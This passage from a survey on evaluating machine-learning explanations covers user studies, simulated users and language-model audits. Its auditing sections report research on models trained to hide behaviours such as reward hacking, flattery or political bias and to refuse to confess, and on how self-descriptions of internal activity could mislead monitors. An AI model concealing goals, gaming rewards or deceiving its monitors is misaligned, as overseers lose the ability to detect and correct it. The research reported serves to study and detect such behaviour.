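Only people who had both a warning and TCAV gave the faulty model a median rating below the middle of the scale. Adebayo and colleagues therefore conclude that the other explanations were ineffective. However, people who had SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty model one point below the sound one, with or without a warning, while people without explanations never rated it lower. Still, a neutral rating of 3 is unlikely to stop a hospital from using the model.

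A warning also makes explanations less necessary. An engineer who suspects the tag can paste it onto a few X-rays and watch the output. This is a more direct test than any saliency map, and the researchers used it to confirm the fault. Explanations would be most valuable for suggesting a cue that nobody had thought of. They can do this when the cue is always visible, as the snow was in Colin and colleagues' pictures of huskies and wolves.

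### Data scientists who believed the charts

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built those problems into a dataset and a model that predicted who earned over $50,000. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the model, five using SHAP and six using a generalised additive model. A generalised additive model adds up a separate effect for each feature, so people can plot each effect directly.

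| Problem | People who noticed it |
|---|---|
| The data came from 1994 | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty explained errors were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| Some missing ages had been filled in with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Two features recorded the same information | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were grouped arbitrarily | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |

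Any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing a problem, but people still found the last four problems, all in the features themselves, only 11 times out of a possible 44. Most noticed the age of the data, but they had been asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work now.

The filled-in ages made the model's predictions jump at exactly 38. One participant saw this on the chart, couldn't explain it, and decided that it "makes sense". Another ran tests, found that the results matched SHAP's for age, and concluded that nothing was wrong. They matched because both reflected the same corrupted data. On average, participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

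Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Some saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less willing to deploy it. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model as ready for deployment.

This is good evidence that experts can misread these tools and miss serious problems while using them, but it doesn't show that the tools made them worse at finding problems, because every participant had one. A fair control group would have had the same notebook and data but no explanations, since participants could have found the surplus of 38-year-olds by counting ages.

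Accurate but irrelevant information can also distract people from a fault. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested 83 people on a model that predicted that Black men would fail a law exam and everyone else would pass. Nobody fully worked out the rule, but 12 of the 28 people in the group with the least information mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either group that also saw accuracy figures or charts.

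### Searching language models for hidden behavior

Researchers can give a language model a goal or habit that it conceals. In an auditing game, people who don't know what it is try to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Marks and colleagues (2025) ran such a game with four teams, three of which found the hidden objective. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means earning high marks in training without doing what the designers intended.

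The game shows that people can find a hidden objective, but four teams are far too few to measure how often. The 95% confidence interval for a success rate of three in four runs from about 19% to 99%. Four teams are also too few to show whether a tool helps. Even if three teams with a tool succeeded and one without it failed, the single failure would fall on that team a quarter of the time if the tool made no difference. The same people can't play again, because they now know the answer.

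Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, which they could start afresh as often as they liked. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The auditor could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work, it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. They repeated this 16 times per model for each tool.

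| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| Auditor chooses how many of the model's answers begin | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't explain anything. A helper model writes a wide variety of prompts, and the auditor reads what comes back.

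Five tools, including the one in the last row, used the model's internal activity. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Among models with weaker training against confessing, success rose by 6.7 percentage points if they had learned their behavior from documents describing it, but hardly changed if they had learned it from example conversations. In the two groups with stronger training against confessing, success fell by 3.5 and 3.8 points. The average over all four groups was close to zero, but the honesty tool lowered it a lot. The other four tools averaged roughly three points higher than chat alone.

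Some individual results were much better. Chat alone revealed one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts. A sparse autoencoder, which finds patterns in a model's internal activity, raised this to 8. An activation oracle, a second model trained to answer questions about that activity, raised it to 14. But a helper model that wrote prompts raised it to 15 without using the model's internal activity.

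Auditors often had useful information but still didn't guess correctly. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found patterns related to the format of programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about code. In Hullman and colleagues' smaller audit of a model trained on toxic comments, descriptions of three internal patterns contained about 96% of the useful information, yet the AI auditor gained little from them.

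These success rates measure only detection. Every model had a hidden behavior, so the auditor couldn't raise a false alarm about a sound one. The auditor also succeeded even if nine of its ten guesses were wrong. Those wrong guesses would matter to a company that had to investigate all ten.

### Why auditors need faithful explanations

A factory worker can check a highlighted part of a circuit board by looking at it, regardless of why the AI highlighted it. An auditor needs the explanation to be faithful, because the auditor is trying to find out what the model relies on. If the model relies on the hospital tag and the explanation leaves it out, a dangerous model may go into use. If the explanation wrongly includes the tag, engineers may spend weeks fixing a sound model.

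Guided Backprop had the best score for highlighting a known tag, but it is also one of the methods whose maps barely change when researchers scramble the model. Researchers who measured only detection would have recommended it, even though it apparently highlights a conspicuous tag whether or not the model uses it.

To find faults in a model, an auditor has to understand the explanation, and a high fidelity score doesn't guarantee that. In a natural language autoencoder, for example, one model describes another model's internal activity in English, and a partner model tries to rebuild the activity from the description. Developers score the descriptions by how closely the rebuilt activity matches the original, which is a kind of fidelity score. Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no such score can guarantee that a reader can tell true accounts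 of the model from false ones. If the describing model and its partner both used "honest" to mean dishonest, the partner could rebuild the activity perfectly from descriptions that mislead readers.

Denamganaï also tested whether the descriptions reveal that a hint in the prompt caused a model's answer. A simple statistical classifier could detect this from the model's internal activity, but monitors that read the descriptions recovered little of this information. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that performance on all its auditing tests improved early in the autoencoders' training, but further training could worsen performance on some tests.

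### Planted faults and real ones

All these experiments assume that people who can find a planted fault can also find a real one. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) called for a shared collection of deliberately faulty models, but warned that results from existing tests might not apply to real use.

A planted fault may be unusually easy to find. Researchers usually add it at the end of training, using data that covers little else, and this can leave clear traces inside the model. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless habits in small language models, one of which was mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that each habit appeared about equally often whichever method they used. The training method still strongly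 affected how easily four interpretability tools could detect a habit. The tools often had more trouble when the researchers worked the habit into the model's ordinary training data, which is closer to how real faults arise.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a model with a planted fault should show that fault reliably and remain about as capable as the model it came from. Otherwise, a tool that works on it may not work on the models people use.

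Karvonen and colleagues searched for odd behavior that language models already had, such as replacing a user's data with a sine wave when converting code to MATLAB. Three tools that had helped with planted behavior didn't help an AI predict whether edits to the prompt would change this natural behavior. The researchers tried hard to find a benefit, and even had another AI adjust the prompts and settings overnight.

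The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the edited detail and the behavior, but hardly ever connected them. The autoencoder's descriptions stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that made a difference. But predicting the effect of an edit differs from finding a fault, so the lack of benefit may come from the task rather than from the faults being real.

People in these tests often know, or can guess, that there is something to find. AuditBench instructed the auditor to identify a planted behavior. A real auditor may be looking at a sound model, or one with a dozen faults, and has to decide when to stop searching.

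A more realistic experiment would ask people to list suspected faults in an ordinary model, and give explanations to a random half of the people. Researchers could check each suspicion by editing the input and measuring the change, as Karvonen and colleagues did for $1 to $2 per investigation. They could then count confirmed faults and false alarms per hour, which is close to what a company would want to know before paying for an explanation tool. They couldn't calculate a detection rate, because nobody would know how many faults were left.

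## Can simulated users stand in for people?

Every extra explanation method in a user study needs more participants or more of their time, so researchers usually test only a few. Professionals are especially hard to recruit. In *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, Chen and Talwalkar (2023) recall that the fraud analysts had to take time out of their normal work. They recommend adding a step between computing scores, such as fidelity, and running studies with people. In this step, a program simulates a user by taking the information a participant would see and attempting the same task. Testing another explanation method then takes more computing time but no more participants.

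### Users made of rules

Ribeiro and colleagues used simulated users when they introduced LIME. They tested it on models that classified book and DVD reviews as positive or negative. They marked a random quarter of the features, mostly words, as untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. The simulated user had to judge from the explanation whether a prediction was untrustworthy. Suppose LIME's weighted sum for "positive" is 0.65 for a review, and an untrustworthy word contributes 0.25 of that. Without the word the sum is 0.40, below the cut-off of 0.50, so the simulated user distrusts the prediction.

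LIME beat the three alternatives, but the test favored it. Two of the alternatives listed features without weights, and the simulated user distrusted any prediction whose list included an untrustworthy feature. With a quarter of the features untrustworthy, only about 6% of random ten-feature lists would contain none of them (0.75¹⁰), so the user would distrust almost every prediction explained by such a list.

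In another simulation, the user chose between two models that looked equally accurate, but one relied more on features that would be useless in practice. LIME again did better than a method that removes words until the prediction changes. Showing cases whose explanations covered many different features also worked better than showing random cases. Both findings held when Ribeiro and colleagues gave people a similar choice between two classifiers of texts about Christianity and atheism, with 100 people per condition. This is encouraging, but the task suited the simulation because people could easily see that a word like "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, and the researchers had built that ability into the simulated user.

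### Users trained on the task

Researchers have to write new rules like these for every task. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained the simulated users instead. For each explanation method, they trained a machine learning model, called an agent, on examples of what a participant would see, paired with the right answers. The agent's accuracy on new examples measured how much that information helped with the task.

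Chen and colleagues compared simulated users with people on three tasks. The first was to predict a model's output, and the human results came from Hase and Bansal's study of students. The second was to say whether increasing one feature would increase the output. The third was to detect the fault that Kaur and colleagues had planted by replacing some people's ages with the average age. For the second and third tasks, Chen and colleagues recruited 20 people online per condition.

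| Task | Explanation | Agent correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | None | 82% | 71% |
| | Anchor | 89% | 76% |
| | LIME | 94% | 82% |
| Predict the effect of a change | None | 56% | 49% |
| | SHAP | 53% | 41% |
| | Additive model's effects | 54% | 46% |
| | LIME | 95% | 69% |
| Detect the faulty ages | Prediction only | 67% | 41% |
| | LIME | 76% | 48% |
| | Additive model's effects | 100% | 64% |
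| | SHAP | 100% | 67% |

The agents in the first two tasks learned from 16 examples, about as many as people saw. They were much more accurate than people, so their scores can't predict how well people will do. But wherever one explanation was far better for the agents, it was also better for people.

Small differences were less reliable. When agents in the second task had 1,000 training examples, SHAP raised their accuracy from 60% to 65%, while people did no better with SHAP than without it. Their 41% accuracy was below the 50% expected from random guessing. People may have misread a positive SHAP value as meaning that increasing the feature would raise the output further. An agent can learn from the right answers to avoid this mistake, but people had feedback on only 15 examples.

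### The fraud analysts' simulated colleagues

In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained agents on payments from the second fraud experiment. The table shows dollar regret, the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions, so lower is better.

| Information | Agent | Analysts | Fraud model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 9.7% | 9.2% | 13.3% |
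| With SHAP | 8.1% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 7.1% | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| With LIME | 10.3% | 11.6% | 16.4% |

No explanation significantly reduced regret for either the agents or the analysts, and Martin and colleagues take this as initial evidence for using simulations. The evidence is weak because two tests too small to detect a modest benefit will usually both fail to find one. On average, SHAP and TreeInterpreter reduced the agents' losses but increased the analysts'. LIME came last for both, but each condition used different payments, and the fraud model alone also did worst on the payments used for LIME. The agents' outputs also predicted the analysts' individual decisions no better than the fraud score did.

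A more fundamental problem with using agents for this task is that they could show no benefit from an explanation that helps people. The agents received all 112 features of each payment as well as the score. Hullman, Guo and Ustun proved that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has the model's inputs and prediction. The better an agent reasons, the less an explanation can help it, even if a hurried analyst would benefit from seeing which six features matter. This was less of a danger when agents had to predict the effect of a change, because each question could concern a different model, and LIME gave them information about that model that they couldn't get from the inputs and prediction.

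The tests with agents suggested a new design, which would show only the score and TreeInterpreter's six features and leave out the other payment details. An agent's regret with this design was 7.2%, almost the same as with all the information. Analysts might work faster from such a short list, but only a trial with analysts could confirm that.

### Language models as participants

Researchers can give a language model a study's instructions and ask it to answer as a participant, without training it for each task. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) tested seven language models this way on a study of counterfactual and causal explanations, in which participants judged whether drivers were over the alcohol limit or whether chemicals were safe. The best two models reproduced six of the study's nine statistical results. All seven matched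 people best when predicting the system's output and worst when rating their own confidence.

In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) made a much larger comparison, using 14 language models and adapted versions of five published studies. They tested whether each language model ranked the conditions in the same order as people did, and measured agreement by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

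| What people did in the original study | Result among people, best condition first | Models with the same result | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned to judge blood alcohol | Counterfactual, causal, no explanation | 8 of 14 | 0.71 |
| Judged incomes | AI with similar cases, no AI, AI with feature attributions | 4 of 14 | 0.67 |
| Improved a model's training data | Facts about data and model, data only, model only | 6 of 14 | 0.57 |
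| Rated their interest in a recommended film | Order of six conditions | 0 of 14 | 0.76 |
| Rated plans for getting a rejected loan approved | Plans needing smaller changes appealed more | 14 of 14 | 0.51 |

Three conditions have only six possible orders, so a random guess would match people's order one time in six and correlate positively with it half the time. Guessing would produce about two matches in 14, so eight matches is well above chance, but four is not. The models also probably learned from much of the same text, so 14 of them provide less evidence than 14 independent tests.

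The human results are uncertain too. In the income study, by Chen, Liao and colleagues, only 13 people did the task, and they performed almost equally well alone and with LIME. A language model that ranks those two conditions in the opposite order may therefore not be wrong. The study's control condition had no AI advice, so even a perfect match between simulated and human results would not show what explanations add to a prediction.

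Kenny and colleagues explain when a language model can get the order right despite getting the scores wrong. If its average score in each condition is the human average plus some error, the order of two conditions is sure to survive when:

difference between the two errors < difference between the two human averages

People in the alcohol study scored 63.6% with counterfactuals and 61.4% with causal explanations. A language model that scored 20 points too high with both would still put them in the right order. If it scored 20 points too high with counterfactuals and 23 too high with causal explanations, it would get 83.6% and 84.4%, reversing the order. Across 26 pairs of conditions, more of the language models got the order right when people's results differed more. Asking a model the same questions thousands of times would make its average more precise but no closer to people's.

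Kenny and colleagues moved the income study's other task, guessing professions from short biographies, to an appendix because the language models did so well without help that explanations had little room to improve their answers. This is reasonable, although they made the decision after seeing the models' accuracy. High accuracy without help will become a bigger problem as language models improve, because they will need help with fewer of the tasks that people find hard.

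### When the reader is also a language model

Lukassen and colleagues used language models as judges to test whether well-written explanations are useful. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote explanations of the SHAP values for 60 weekly forecasts of a household's electricity use. The same two models then made 2,730 judgments in five experiments. In the comparisons below, they received the forecast, its inputs and the SHAP values, with or without the written explanation, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

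| Task | Correct without text | Correct with text | Confidence without text | Confidence with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% | 3.81 | 3.92 |
| The same, with a placebo test | 45.0% | 47.9% | 3.81 | 3.95 |
| Predict the effect of changing an input | 53.3% | 57.9% | 3.97 | 4.00 |
| Estimate errors after studying examples | 36.4% | 40.5% | 3.57 | 3.57 |
| Recognise a normal forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% | 3.98 | 3.99 |
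| Recognise a forecast from corrupted data | 30.0% | 15.0% | 3.82 | 3.89 |

The last two rows are from the same experiment. In the placebo test, some judgments came with text about a different week. For those judgments, accuracy was 45.8% and confidence was 3.90, close to the results with the right text.

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raised confidence without improving accuracy. However, the part of the increase in confidence due to the text was statistically significant only in the placebo experiment, where it was 0.14 points. The accuracy results also don't rule out a benefit. For predicting the effect of a change, the text could have done anything from lowering the odds of a correct answer by a fifth to more than doubling them. The clearest result is that text halved the detection of corrupted data, because the language models wrote sensible-sounding accounts of absurd inputs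 and then treated those accounts as correct.

This is direct evidence about systems in which a language model reads the explanations, but weak evidence about people. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues found that simulated users matched people least well on confidence. The fraud analysts became more confident with genuine explanations but not with placebos. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that fluent text would mislead people even more. That is possible, but someone who pays the heating bill might notice an absurdly low forecast for January. The result for corrupted data is worth testing on people.

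### Why a good match may not last

A language model may match a published study because it has read the results. To avoid this, Kenny and colleagues replaced the alcohol task, whose formula is widely known, with invented data. They also asked GPT-4o to recall the ratings from the film study, which dates from 2000, and its answers had a correlation of only 0.21 with the real ones. This is weak evidence against memorization, because a model can still be influenced by results it can't recall. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which only one of 53 comparisons between language models and people tested new scenarios.

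A re-run of 156 psychology and management experiments with simulated participants reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, depending on the model, but also found significant effects in up to 83% of cases where people had shown none. Suppose 20 of 100 explanation designs really help people. At those rates, simulations would find a benefit for about 16 of the 20, but also for about 66 of the other 80. Only about a fifth of the designs that passed would help, the same as picking at random. These rates are the extremes, and some of the original experiments may have missed real effects. But false alarms are a serious problem in research on explanations, where the true benefit is often close to zero.

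Another difference is that a program processes all the information it receives, whereas many people skip an explanation when they already agree with the AI. Language models also interpret questions differently from people. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made small wording changes that greatly changed a question's meaning, and the models' answers diverged from people's. This was true even of a model that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. Schröder and colleagues recommend checking models' answers against people's for every new use.

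Researchers can build that check into the study by combining a few human answers with many simulated ones. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

estimate = average of all simulated answers + average of (human answer − simulated answer) where both exist

If 100 simulated participants average 70% correct and their human counterparts average 60%, the simulation overestimates accuracy by 10 percentage points. An average of 72% across all 1,000 simulated participants would then be corrected to 72 − 10 = 62%. This correction removes the language model's bias, provided the 100 cases are representative. Hullman and colleagues note that the gain in precision may be modest, because it depends on how closely the simulated answers match the human ones.

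### Participants who ask a chatbot

Simulated answers can also get into a study without the researchers' knowledge. Paid online participants can paste the questions into a chatbot or have an AI agent complete the whole study. Most of the online experiments described so far took place before this was easy, but newer ones are vulnerable to it.

The effect on the results depends on how the AI responds to explanations:

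measured benefit = (1 − s) × benefit to people + s × benefit to the AI

When some of the answers in an online study come from chatbots, the measured effect of an explanation depends on their share. If an explanation improves people's accuracy by five points but does nothing for chatbots, and a fifth of the answers come from chatbots, the measured benefit will be four points. If explanations don't help people but make chatbots agree with the advice more often, the study could show an effect on reliance that comes entirely from chatbots. Attention checks are a poor defence because chatbots are less likely than most people to miss an instruction. Supervised sessions are safer, but they lose much of the speed and low cost of recruiting online.

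### What to drop before a human trial

Simulated users are most useful for discarding weak designs. If a well-trained agent can't do a task with the information on the screen, people probably can't either, unless they know something the agent doesn't. Chen and colleagues found that agents given SHAP explanations detected the faulty ages 63% of the time from one record and almost always from 100 or more. They therefore showed people charts of 1,000 records instead of running a trial with only a few.

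Simulations can also reveal badly worded questions. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a tool that creates 50 simulated participants with different backgrounds. Researchers read the reasoning behind the simulated answers to see whether every participant understood a question as intended.

It is riskier to discard an explanation because a language model ranked it low. In the study of training data, people did best with facts about both the data and the model, but two of the strongest language models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.8 Opus, didn't rank that condition first. Researchers should therefore use several models and drop only designs that do clearly worse with all of them. They could also include a placebo and an explanation that has already helped people on a similar task. If the simulated users can't tell those two apart, researchers have no reason to trust their results on the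 new designs.
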